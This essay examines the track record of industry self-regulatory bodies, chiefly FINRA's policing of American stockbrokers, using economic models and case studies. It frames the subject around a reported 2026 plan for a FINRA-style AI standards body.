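# The track record of industry self-regulatory bodies and what it shows for AI

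## What is a self-regulatory body, and how could we tell that one had worked?

A self-regulatory body is a private organisation through which an industry sets rules for its own firms and, in some cases, enforces them. The practice is old. Guilds of merchants and craftsmen set and enforced quality standards for their members to protect the reputation of their goods. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a report that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

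Whether that is a promising plan depends partly on how earlier bodies fared, and those bodies differ a good deal. A law article, *Governing AI Without Agencies*, describes a range from voluntary codes to organisations with binding rulebooks, audits and serious sanctions. Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, studied only the strict end, where an industry can issue binding law for itself but a federal agency supervises it. That definition excludes the American television ratings, which a federal agency approved but does not enforce. It also excludes organisations that write technical standards, because they cannot punish anyone, and the state boards that license professions.

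FINRA is the kind of body Hammond means. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), but "supervised SRO" is clearer because firms must join by law and a government agency oversees the organisation. "Self-regulatory body" is a broader term that also covers voluntary schemes.

### Six questions to ask of any scheme

To place a scheme on this range, it helps to ask who writes the rules, who must join, who pays, who checks compliance, what the penalty is for a breach, and which government agency backs the scheme.

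FINRA publishes unusually complete information about its powers, board and funding. It writes rules for its member firms, examines them, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law, according to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024). Most of its board members come from outside the industry and cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Its funding comes mainly from member fees, with some from selling data and services and some from work that other regulators hire it to do, according to FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026).

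A brokerage firm must join an SRO before it can open for business. According to the registration guide of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, that SRO must be FINRA for almost any firm that trades outside the exchanges it belongs to. In 2024 FINRA expelled four firms, barred 182 people from the industry and ordered $75.6 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of wrongful gains), according to its *Key Statistics*.

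A *backstop* is a government regulator that is able and willing to act when the private body does not. For FINRA, that role falls to the SEC, which must approve its rules and regularly examines it. A regulator's willingness to act is harder to establish than its ability. Hammond argues that agencies tend to defer to the SROs they oversee and that courts then defer to the agencies, so a rule the industry wrote for itself may pass two reviews without close scrutiny. Hammond also notes that lawyers usually treat capture, meaning control of a regulator by the firms it is supposed to regulate, as a failure of regulation, but SROs are designed to be controlled by their industry. The danger in an SRO is that the industry will shut out the people the rules exist to protect, put pressure on its weaker members, or let the rules weaken to whatever the least careful firm can accept.

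The table lists FINRA with five other schemes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) assigns age ratings to video games in North America. Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a user around the web. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) governs American college sport. Forest certification labels wood from forests that meet a standard of good management.

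| Scheme | Who writes the rules? | Who must join? | Who pays? | Who checks? | Penalty | Government agency behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with advice from member firms | Most brokerage firms, by law | Mainly member firms | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion, a bar from the industry | The SEC, which approves its rules and examines it |
| IIHS | Its own researchers, who choose the tests | Nobody; carmakers are not members | Car insurers | The institute, at its own test centre | A poor rating, in public | None; federal car safety rules run separately |
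| ESRB | The board, which the games industry's trade association set up | Nobody by law, but console makers and large shops expect a rating | Game publishers | The board's own staff | Fines, corrected labels | None supervises it; the Federal Trade Commission has monitored the industry |
| Do Not Track | A working group at a web standards consortium, which never finished | Nobody | Nobody; browser makers built the setting | Nobody | None | None; the Federal Trade Commission encouraged it |
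| NCAA | Member colleges | Nobody by law, but only members can play in its championships | Mainly broadcasters, for the right to show its championships | NCAA investigators, and colleges that report themselves | Lost scholarships, fines, bans from post-season play | None; courts can strike down its rules under antitrust law |
| Forest certification | One label's members include environmental groups; rival labels grew out of the timber trade | Nobody by law, but some buyers of wood ask for a label | Forest owners and wood companies | Outside auditors, whom the owner hires | Loss of the certificate | None; national forest law runs separately |

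Several answers in the "must join" column fall between yes and no. No statute requires a publisher to submit a game for rating, but a publisher has little choice if it can't otherwise get the game onto a console or a store shelf. Console makers and retailers are *chokepoints*, parties that firms cannot do business without and that can therefore make them follow the rules.

The six schemes differ in kind, and two of them fit the definition badly. The highway institute is a way for insurers to grade carmakers' products, not for carmakers to regulate themselves. Insurers founded it in 1959 through three associations that represented 80 per cent of the American car insurance market, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Insurers and their associations still provide all of its support, according to IIHS's *Member groups*, and insurers have to settle the claims when cars crash. The institute buys the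 cars for its regular tests from dealers, as IIHS's *About our tests* explains, so it does not need a carmaker's consent. The other poor fit is Do Not Track, a technical signal that the browser attached to each request for a web page. No organisation existed to make websites obey it.

Even the schemes that fit better have different aims. The ESRB rates games so that parents know what is in them, but the ratings don't restrict what publishers can include. The NCAA long limited what colleges could give their athletes, and a limit like that saves members money whether or not it benefits anyone else. So it would make little sense to treat the share of the six that succeeded as the success rate of self-regulation. The six are useful for comparison because some were backed by a law, some had a chokepoint, and Do Not Track had neither.

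### Four meanings of "it worked"

Claims that a scheme succeeded can rest on four different measurements, which get harder to make as they get more informative.

The easiest measure is participation, the number of firms that joined. It is almost useless for judging FINRA, because the law requires firms to belong. FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms in 2025, a fall of roughly 6 per cent, and attributed the decline to factors such as competition, the cost of technology and regulation, and owners' succession planning. The decline shouldn't be taken as a sign that firms rejected the rules. Participation is more informative in a voluntary scheme, but high participation isn't always a good sign, because firms can easily sign up to rules that require nothing of them.

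Compliance is the extent to which members follow the rules once they have joined. It is hard to observe because people who break rules tend to hide it, and the number caught depends on how hard someone looked. FINRA reports that it barred 246 people in 2020 and 182 in 2024. The fall could mean that brokers became more honest, that FINRA looked less hard, or that it closed more cases informally. FINRA warns that its count of formal actions leaves out the many investigations that ended without one.

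Another measure is the outcome, meaning the harm the rules are meant to reduce, such as deaths, pollution or cheated customers. Perfect compliance with a weak rule can leave the outcome unchanged. It is also hard to judge a scheme by its outcomes when the harm is rare, because a decade without a disaster could be the result of either a good scheme or luck.

The last measure compares the outcome with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the scheme. Most people have this comparison in mind when they ask if a body worked, but it is the only one of the four measures that nobody can observe directly.

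Figures from IIHS illustrate the difference between compliance and outcomes. When it began rating cars in 1995, about half of them earned marginal or poor marks in its first crash test, but virtually all have earned good ones since the 2013 model year. Those ratings are close to a measure of compliance, since carmakers learned to build cars that pass the test. Road deaths are a measure of the outcome, and IIHS reports that fewer people die on American roads than in 1979, even though the population and the miles driven have both grown. It credits much of the improvement to safer vehicles.

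But 1979 is sixteen years before the first rating. The federal government had begun its own crash tests in the late 1970s, as IIHS itself notes, and the institute started its ratings to fill gaps in that programme. Over the same decades, states passed seat belt laws and cars gained airbags. The institute campaigned for some of these changes, which makes its own effect even harder to isolate. The death figures would look much the same whether the ratings had saved many lives or few. To find out, someone would have to compare cars or drivers that differed in their exposure to the ratings and in little else.

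### Why improving members prove so little

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that half the firms in an industry join a safety scheme and half stay out. In the year before it starts, each half has 1,000 accidents. Five years later the count looks like this:

| | Accidents before | Accidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Non-members | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |

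We can estimate the scheme's effect by subtracting the change in accidents among non-members from the change among members. Members cut accidents by 10 per cent, from 1,000 to 900, but firms that never joined cut theirs by 20 per cent, so something else must have been making the whole industry safer, perhaps better machinery or a tougher inspectorate. If members had followed the same path as non-members, they would have ended with 800 accidents. An annual report that gave only the members' figure would be truthful, but its readers would probably conclude that the scheme had worked.

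(900 − 1,000) − (800 − 1,000) = −100 + 200 = +100

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Here it gives 100 more accidents than expected, so the scheme shows no benefit even though all its members improved. Before-and-after figures mislead in this way because they include the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

This calculation is not enough to conclude that the scheme did harm, because it assumes that without the scheme, members' records would have changed as much as non-members' did. Firms do not join at random, and whatever leads a firm to join may also affect its record, a problem known as *selection effects*.

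This bias can make a scheme look better or worse than it is. Suppose the firms that join are the careful ones, which already have two accidents a year per thousand workers while the rest have six. Members will look three times as safe even if the scheme has prevented no accidents. They will also have less room to improve, so a comparison of percentage changes may make a useful scheme look useless. Firms with poor records may also join for the cover that membership gives them (adverse selection), and then members will look worse than they would if the scheme had drawn a representative sample of the industry.

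A scheme can also look effective because of when firms join it. A firm that averages ten accidents a year might have fifteen in an unlucky year and join a scheme because of the bad publicity. If it has ten again the next year, its accidents will have fallen by a third even though the scheme did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes any programme that people turn to just after things have gone badly look better than it is.

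Researchers have partial remedies. They can pair each member with a non-member of similar size and past record, but this accounts only for differences they can observe, which usually don't include the quality of a firm's management. They can also follow the same firms for several years before and after they join, which at least shows whether members' conduct was already diverging from that of non-members. The best comparisons come from accidents of history that made some firms join and kept others out for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Where everyone must join, as with FINRA, there are hardly any non-members, so researchers need other comparisons, such as between brokers who came under a rule at different times, or between members and people who sell similar advice under a different regulator.

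Non-members can also be a poor guide to what would have happened without the scheme, because the scheme may have changed their behaviour too. If they copied the members' safety manual, the scheme caused part of their 20 per cent fall, and the calculation above wrongly subtracts that part from the scheme's effect.

A larger difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the scheme. Suppose that legislators in the invented industry had been ready to pass a safety law that would have cut every firm's accidents by 30 per cent, but dropped the bill when the industry announced its scheme. Without the scheme, members and non-members alike would have ended with 700 accidents. Comparing the two groups cannot reveal this loss, because both went without the law. If no law was ever coming, the loss is zero and non-members are a fair benchmark. Whether a law was coming in a real case is usually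 a judgement about politics, and people who agree on every accident figure can still disagree about it.

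## Why would competitors police one another, and when should they be expected to fail?

In a hypothetical industry, ten firms make the same product, and each can save $8 million by cutting back on safety. Each firm that does so raises the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost every firm $50 million, because customers and legislators would blame the whole industry.

A firm that cuts saves 8 and adds only 1 to its own expected losses, since 2 per cent of 50 is 1. Cutting is worthwhile whatever the other nine do, so all ten cut. The chance of an accident then rises by 20 percentage points, so each firm saves 8 but its expected losses rise by 10. All ten would be better off if nobody cut, so they have a reason to want rules for one another, but none has a reason to obey them. If nine firms keep to the rules, the tenth can be a *free rider*, gaining 7 by cutting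 while still enjoying the good name that the others paid for.

### What would stop a firm from cutting?

A penalty has to cost the firm more than the 7 it stands to gain. Suppose inspectors catch one cut in four. The firm then weighs a quarter of the fine against its gain, so the fine works only if

0.25 × fine > 8 − 1, which means fine > 28.

That is three and a half times what the firm saved. If inspectors caught every second cut, anything over 14 would do.

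A voluntary body will struggle to collect a penalty of 28. A firm can resign instead of paying, so the body can't collect more than membership is worth to the firm. The body can collect more if the law requires firms to belong, or if it controls access to something they need to operate, because a firm that resigns then loses its business as well as its membership.

The temptation to cut is also weaker in an industry of a few large firms. If the ten firms merged into two equal ones, each could save 40 by cutting, but would raise the risk of an accident by 10 points and lose 250 if one happened. Cutting would still be profitable, since the firm would save 40 and add 25 to its own expected losses. But at the same rate of detection, a fine just over 60, or one and a half times the saving, would be enough to deter it.

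Persuading firms to join is a separate problem. If one of the ten stays outside and cuts, the nine members each expect to lose 1, which is still better than losing 2 with no agreement. With two outsiders, the members lose 2 each, which is no better than having no agreement. So this scheme needs at least nine firms. That requirement can help hold it together, because each of the nine knows that leaving would make the agreement pointless. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found something similar in ten years of data on the chemical industry. The evidence was consistent with firms taking part to keep a generally useful institution alive, rather than to get a benefit reserved for members.

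### Why does one firm's accident hurt the others?

The example assumes that an accident at one firm hurts all ten. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain this by *shared reputation*. Outsiders can rarely see how careful a particular firm is, so they judge it by its industry. Governments sometimes do the same. When American officials could not tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Investors also judge firms this way. In one study that Barnett and King cite, a recall by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than it cost the company that recalled its cars.

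Their own test used the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. At the end of the decade, the American industry's trade association launched a safety pledge called Responsible Care. Barnett and King followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations through 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they excluded the firm responsible and measured how much the other firms' share prices differed over five days from what the general market would predict.

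Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the pledge the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and after the pledge it was negligible.

The evidence for the rise after Bhopal is thin, since only about 4 per cent of the observations predate the disaster. The evidence for the fall after the pledge is only a before-and-after comparison, although Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal were fading and found no sign of it. Their comparison of accidents is more persuasive. Once the pledge existed, an accident at a member firm did less damage to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member, but members got no extra protection when another firm had an accident. Members therefore seem to have helped the whole industry, including the free riders.

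The plants did not necessarily become safer. Earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms, which is partly why Barnett and King suspect that members had become better at reassuring people. In the ten-firm example, the industry can reduce its expected losses either by making accidents rarer or by reducing the 50 that each accident costs it. Plant tours and advertising might do the second without any change to the plants.

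### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Suppose the advertising works, and an accident now costs each firm 30 instead of 50. If all ten cut safety, each expects to lose 6, which is less than the 8 it saves. The firms no longer have a reason of their own to restore safety, though people near the plants are in as much danger as before.

The threat of a law can give competitors a reason to police one another. Suppose each cut prevented is worth 3 to the neighbours, so a law against all ten cuts would be worth 30 to them, and campaigning for it would cost them 12. If the industry voluntarily reverses six of the cuts, the law would prevent only four more. Those are worth 12, which is no more than the campaign would cost. Each reversal costs the industry 2 on balance, because it gives up a saving of 8 but avoids expected losses of 6. Reversing six cuts therefore costs the industry 12, compared with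 20 under the law.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out the general version of this argument. They treat politics as a market that consumers can enter at a cost, and firms as incumbents trying to keep them out. As in most models of this kind, the incumbents make entry less attractive, here by giving consumers part of what they want.

On these assumptions, the voluntary scheme leaves the neighbours as well off as a successful campaign would. They get safety worth 18 without campaigning, and a campaign would have left them with 30 − 12, which is also 18. This holds only if they can see what the firms have done and the firms cannot undo it once the campaigners have disbanded. If legislators would have passed the law without any campaign, the voluntary scheme leaves the neighbours 12 worse off.

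Maxwell and colleagues report that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose. They used membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, but it is an imperfect one, since places with more conservationists may also have more demanding customers and stricter local inspectors. The finding is also about how much firms polluted, whether or not a self-regulatory body organised them.

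Going first can also hurt a firm. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, point out that a firm that restrains itself shows the regulator how much it can manage. If legislation follows anyway, the regulator may demand more of that firm than of its dirtier rivals.

### What happens when the members run the regulator?

In the original example, where accidents cost 50, members suffer when one of them cheats, so they might well vote for a fine of 28. They have much less reason to punish cheating that hurts only customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty modeled that case in *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000) and developed the model further in a 2005 article.

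A customer hires a broker to make an investment. Only the broker sees how it turns out, so the broker can report a poor result and pocket the difference. Customers can keep a broker honest with the threat of investigation and punishment, or with a success fee so large that lying isn't worth the risk. The self-regulator decides how often to investigate, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible. If it investigates rarely, the threat is weak and customers have to pay larger fees. Brokers who compete fiercely on everything else thereby recover much of the profit they would have lost to competition. DeMarzo and colleagues show that if brokers are indifferent to risk, they do as well as a monopolist.

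Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers on the model. A good investment yields 200 and a poor one 20, so a lying broker can keep 180. If *p* is the share of poor results that someone investigates, and a broker caught lying loses everything, the fee needed to keep a cautious broker honest is

fee = 180 × (1 − *p*)².

With no investigations, the customer must pay the full 180. At an investigation rate of 32 per cent the fee falls to about 83, and at 67 per cent to about 20. The table shows the resulting payoffs, first with no government regulator and then with a government backstop that sees what the self-regulator is doing and adds its own investigations if customers would gain from them.

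| Poor results the self-regulator investigates | Brokers, no backstop | Customers, no backstop | Brokers, with backstop | Customers, with backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 13 | 11 | 13 |

Without a government backstop, the brokers choose 32 per cent, which earns them 17. They don't choose zero, because few customers would then invest. With a backstop, 32 per cent earns them only 10, because the government steps in. Its investigations cost four times as much as the self-regulator's, and customers, who bear the cost, take their money elsewhere. The brokers now do best at 67 per cent, which earns them 11. The government then has nothing left to investigate, so the threat of investigation is enough to change what the brokers choose.

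Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play this game in pairs, one as the self-regulator and one as the government. In the last few of ten rounds, between 50 and 60 per cent of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. This is decent support for the reasoning, but the players had a table of the payoffs, which real governments don't have.

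A bigger worry is the assumption that the government can see how often the self-regulator investigates. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) considers a self-regulator that can announce a strict policy and then carry out a lax one. A government that cannot trust the announcement does the investigating itself, at the higher cost, and the self-regulator stops investigating. Van Koten's fairly light remedy is to have someone check that the self-regulator follows its announced policy. The SEC's examinations of FINRA are a check of this kind.

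Members who control the rules can also use them against outsiders. The ten firms might require a safety device that they all already own but a newcomer would have to buy for 20. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in his speech *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that self-regulation can let firms damage, out of public sight, rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market. He also thought that many schemes brought real benefits and that antitrust law should leave those alone. But a single rule can both make a product safer and keep a competitor out.

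### Who joins a scheme that nobody checks?

Customers who cannot judge safety for themselves might pay more for a badge they could trust. Suppose a badge brings in 3 units of extra sales and costs 1 in membership fees. If nobody checks, a firm that has cut safety can join and gain 2 without improving. Suppose also that three of the industry's ten firms run safe plants and their customers already know it. The badge brings them perhaps 0.5, less than the fee, so they stay out, and this adverse selection leaves the seven careless firms as the only members.

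A reliable *third-party audit*, a check by someone who is neither the firm nor its trade association, reverses the incentive. A careless firm would have to give up 7 to gain 2, so it stays out, and the badge becomes worth more to careful firms because customers can trust it. Barnett and King add that customers or other observers must be able to reward or punish firms individually. A badge is of little use to a firm if a nervous public boycotts the whole industry.

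Firms that join a self-regulatory program in good faith can still let their standards slip, because the rest of the industry bears much of the cost. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem, moral hazard, alongside adverse selection and free riding. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose by taking their business away, and can leave customers worse off.

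### What should the cases show?

If these arguments are roughly right, the record of real schemes should contain several patterns:

- Schemes start, or get stricter, after a scandal or when a law looks likely, and they slacken when the threat fades.
- Penalties stay small wherever a firm can leave the scheme and keep trading.
- Members enforce the rules that protect members more keenly than the rules that protect customers.
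- Without outside checks, members behave no better than non-members, and sometimes worse.
- Firms put most effort into the harms that outsiders can see.

If a self-regulatory body got its members to make costly changes with no law, chokepoint or government threat behind it, that would be strong evidence against this view.

The models also assume that firms know the odds of an accident. If managers in the ten firms believed that each cut added only half a percentage point to the risk, they would expect a combined accident loss of 2.5 from cutting, against a saving of 8, and would see no need for a scheme. An accident may prompt self-regulation partly because it leads managers to raise estimates like that.

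The models also leave out professional pride. Some engineers will refuse to sign off a dangerous plant even if the fine is trivial, and a manager may fear exposure in front of colleagues more than a fine of 28. Barnett and King acknowledge that the chemical pledge relied mainly on peer pressure, with little or no formal punishment, and the operators of American nuclear plants relied on it even more. But for shame to work, managers have to know one another and expect to meet again, which is easier to arrange among ten firms than among FINRA's three thousand.

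## How well has FINRA policed American stockbrokers?

FINRA depends on compulsory membership and the backing of the SEC because it oversees too many people to rely on shame. About 630,000 brokers work under its rules, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

### How the system works

A new rule starts with FINRA's board, which often asks firms and the public to comment on a draft. FINRA then files the proposal with the SEC, which generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject it (FINRA, 2026).

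According to FINRA, its board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. The board appoints the public members from its nominating committee's list, and the public has no vote. Member firms elect people to industry seats, including three reserved for small firms, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

Firms pay FINRA fees based on their revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) forecasts operating revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million, about 10 per cent less than it budgeted for 2025. Fees exceeded forecasts by so much that FINRA returned $150 million to its members. FINRA leaves fines out of its budget so that its staff have no financial reason to impose them.

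In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, about three for every ten firms, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause. It is now moving some lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, with monitoring in between.

Its sanctions for the last two full years look like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People barred from the industry | 182 | 187 |
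| People suspended | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 4 | 1 |
| Restitution to customers | $24.0 million | $17.1 million |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Suspensions fell by a third and bars hardly changed, but fines, restitution and disgorgement together rose from $87 million to $154 million. These figures can support either the view that FINRA has become more lenient or the view that it has become stricter. The number of actions also depends on what is counted. FINRA itself reported 730 new actions for 2024, a figure that includes minor rule violations and cases it handled for stock exchanges.

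A broker who contests a charge goes before a FINRA hearing panel, then FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then the SEC and finally a federal appeals court. Frank Black, who ran a small firm in North Carolina, waited ten years to reach a court over sanctions of a little more than $70,000, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that supports his appeal (NCLA, 2026). FINRA took four of those years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a partial rerun of the case took another two.

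### How control moved towards the government

The SEC had a much smaller role at first. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves while the SEC held powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared those powers to a shotgun that the government would keep "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use" but hoped never to use. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded away from the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, the following year.

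The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes what happened next as the federalisation of self-regulation. The private bodies fell short of what regulation needed in some areas, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over them. More of their rules and disciplinary decisions now needed federal approval or review, and the SEC could rewrite a rule itself. It also used informal pressure. By the institute's account, the SEC moved from its place behind the door, in Douglas's image, to direct involvement in regulation.

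On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to shift control further by taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the database of orders and trades across American markets that FINRA and the exchanges run together. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC concluded that dividing control among 29 owners had made the database hard to administer. At one point the system cost nearly $250 million a year to run.

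This history makes FINRA's record hard to interpret. Because the SEC approves every FINRA rule and can reverse every penalty, it deserves part of the credit for what FINRA achieves and part of the blame for what FINRA misses. No study can easily separate the SEC's effect from FINRA's.

### The missing odd eighths

NASD's worst failure was in policing its members' prices. In the early 1990s NASD owned Nasdaq, the market where dealers traded the shares of companies such as Apple and Intel, and also policed those dealers. A dealer makes money from the spread, the gap between the price it pays for a share and the higher price it sells at. Prices on most shares moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents.

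William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 of the most active Nasdaq shares. In *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), they reported that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them at prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Dealers who use only even eighths are quoting in quarters, so the narrowest spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose $250 to the dealers instead of $125.

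Christie and Schultz compared these shares with 100 others of similar price and company size on the New York and American Stock Exchanges, where quotes used all the eighths. They could not explain the difference by the characteristics of the shares, and concluded that they could not rule out tacit collusion.

Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, the two economists found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths almost immediately, and that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. No obvious dealing cost could have halved so quickly, so the sudden change is better evidence of an understanding among dealers than the original pattern was.

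The comparison with the New York exchange doesn't show that self-regulation caused the problem, though, because that exchange also regulated its own members. Nasdaq differed in that competing dealers set the quotes, and customers had few ways to undercut them with their own orders. The affair is better evidence about enforcement, because NASD's own data contained a pattern that cost investors money, and two academics found it before NASD acted.

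In August 1996 the SEC concluded that NASD had not adequately investigated its members or enforced its rules, and that Nasdaq's dealers had undue influence over how it regulated them. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the settlement imposed 14 undertakings, including an independent internal audit and strong representation on NASD's board for people from outside the industry. The SEC's report also criticised NASD for pursuing traders who used its small-order system to profit at dealers' expense, while neglecting the dealers' own breaches. DeMarzo and colleagues' model would lead one to expect something close to this, with members enforcing the rules that protect them.

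NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and merged with the regulatory arm of the New York exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

### What brokers' records show

With the conflict over Nasdaq gone, the regulator still had to do the ordinary work of keeping brokers from cheating customers. The best evidence on misconduct comes from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of complaints and penalties against individual brokers.

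*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's BrokerCheck database to follow every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Misconduct included customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, sanctions by a regulator, and dismissals after allegations. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms the share was above 15 per cent. Roughly a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. Advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

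About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. So around seven in ten either kept their jobs or were back in the industry by then. FINRA imposed 187 bars in 2025, or about three for every ten thousand brokers.

Some of that contrast is an artefact, because a broker's record builds up over a whole career while bars are counted annually. A firm may also settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more, and few people would want a lifetime ban for every settlement. The repeat offending is more troubling, since FINRA already held the records that predicted it.

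None of this measures FINRA's effect, because the study compares advisers with a record to the average adviser, and both groups were subject to the same regulation. Until 1983, a few brokers worked at firms that chose direct SEC supervision over NASD membership, but those firms may have differed from the rest in other ways. Comparing brokers with investment advisers, who answer to the SEC or state regulators, is hard today because many people are both. By FINRA's count, 331,802 of its 639,723 registered representatives were also investment advisers in 2025.

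The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* cites a rougher figure from a study by the research firm Alpha Architect. The study found that about 30 per cent of the brokers FINRA sanctions are still active within two years, and that the firms that hire them have a 25 per cent higher rate of later misconduct. Here too, careless firms may be more willing to hire brokers with a record of misconduct, in which case the hiring did not cause all of the extra misconduct.

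The database is also incomplete, because brokers can ask to have complaints erased. The request goes to arbitrators in FINRA's own dispute system, and a court then confirms their decision. Erasure is meant mainly for complaints that are false or clearly mistaken. *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), by Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, found that brokers who had won an erasure were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct.

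If arbitrators had removed only baseless complaints, we would expect these brokers to look more like everyone else. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since a broker who sells risky products to many small investors will attract more complaints, including false ones. But customers would still want to see a complaint that predicts trouble, whatever the reason it does. Erasing complaints also means that studies based on the public record, including that of Egan and his colleagues, probably understate misconduct. In 2023 FINRA tightened the procedure and required arbitrators to be unanimous. The study covers earlier years, so it doesn't show whether that helped.

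### Stanford and Madoff

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, who ran a well-known brokerage firm, confessed to also running a Ponzi scheme. In February 2009 the SEC charged Allen Stanford with fraud. His brokerage firm had sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. Both firms were FINRA members, and FINRA's board set up a special committee to find out what its examiners had missed.

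In its September 2009 report, the committee harshly criticized the handling of the Stanford case. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five different sources had given NASD credible information that the certificates might be a fraud. Staff did not follow the warnings through, partly because they doubted that a certificate from a foreign bank counted as a security and therefore fell under their authority. The committee was gentler about the Madoff case, in which the fraud ran through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction. FINRA's examiners had looked mainly at the brokerage side, but they had still come across facts that they should have pursued.

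The review deserves some suspicion because FINRA was examining its own failure, and one of the recommendations was that FINRA seek more power over investment advisers. But the review also included the five warnings, which a whitewash would probably have left out.

These cases can't give a failure rate for self-regulation, because they are famous for being failures and there is no matching list of frauds that an examiner stopped early. They do offer one useful comparison. The SEC also had jurisdiction over both men, and it did no better than FINRA despite having more power and at least as much warning. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received detailed complaints about Madoff since 1992 and never properly investigated whether his trades were real. In a second report, the inspector general found that SEC examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme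 since 1997.

That counts against both FINRA's critics and its defenders. It suggests that moving brokers to the SEC would not have caught either fraud, but also that two regulators can both fail to act on the same firm. If each assumes the other is dealing with the problem, adding a second regulator may even make the first less careful.

### Can a private body hold this much power?

FINRA can end a broker's career, and the people it punishes have increasingly challenged in court a private company's right to do so. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private party coercive public power without government supervision. Courts have accepted private bodies that help to regulate, provided that a government agency supervises them and has the final say. The more a body can impose on people without their consent, the closer that supervision must be. This would also apply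 to an AI regulator built on FINRA's model.

*FINRA Under Fire*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, sets out the dilemma that challengers pose for FINRA. If FINRA is private, they argue, it has too much government power for the supervision it receives. If it is part of the government, they argue, its hearing officers hold executive power without the kind of appointment the Constitution requires.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, has pressed this argument furthest. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop these practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued FINRA that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel the firm, alleging that it had violated the order more than 35,000 times and collected more than $4 million in unreasonable fees, according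 to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

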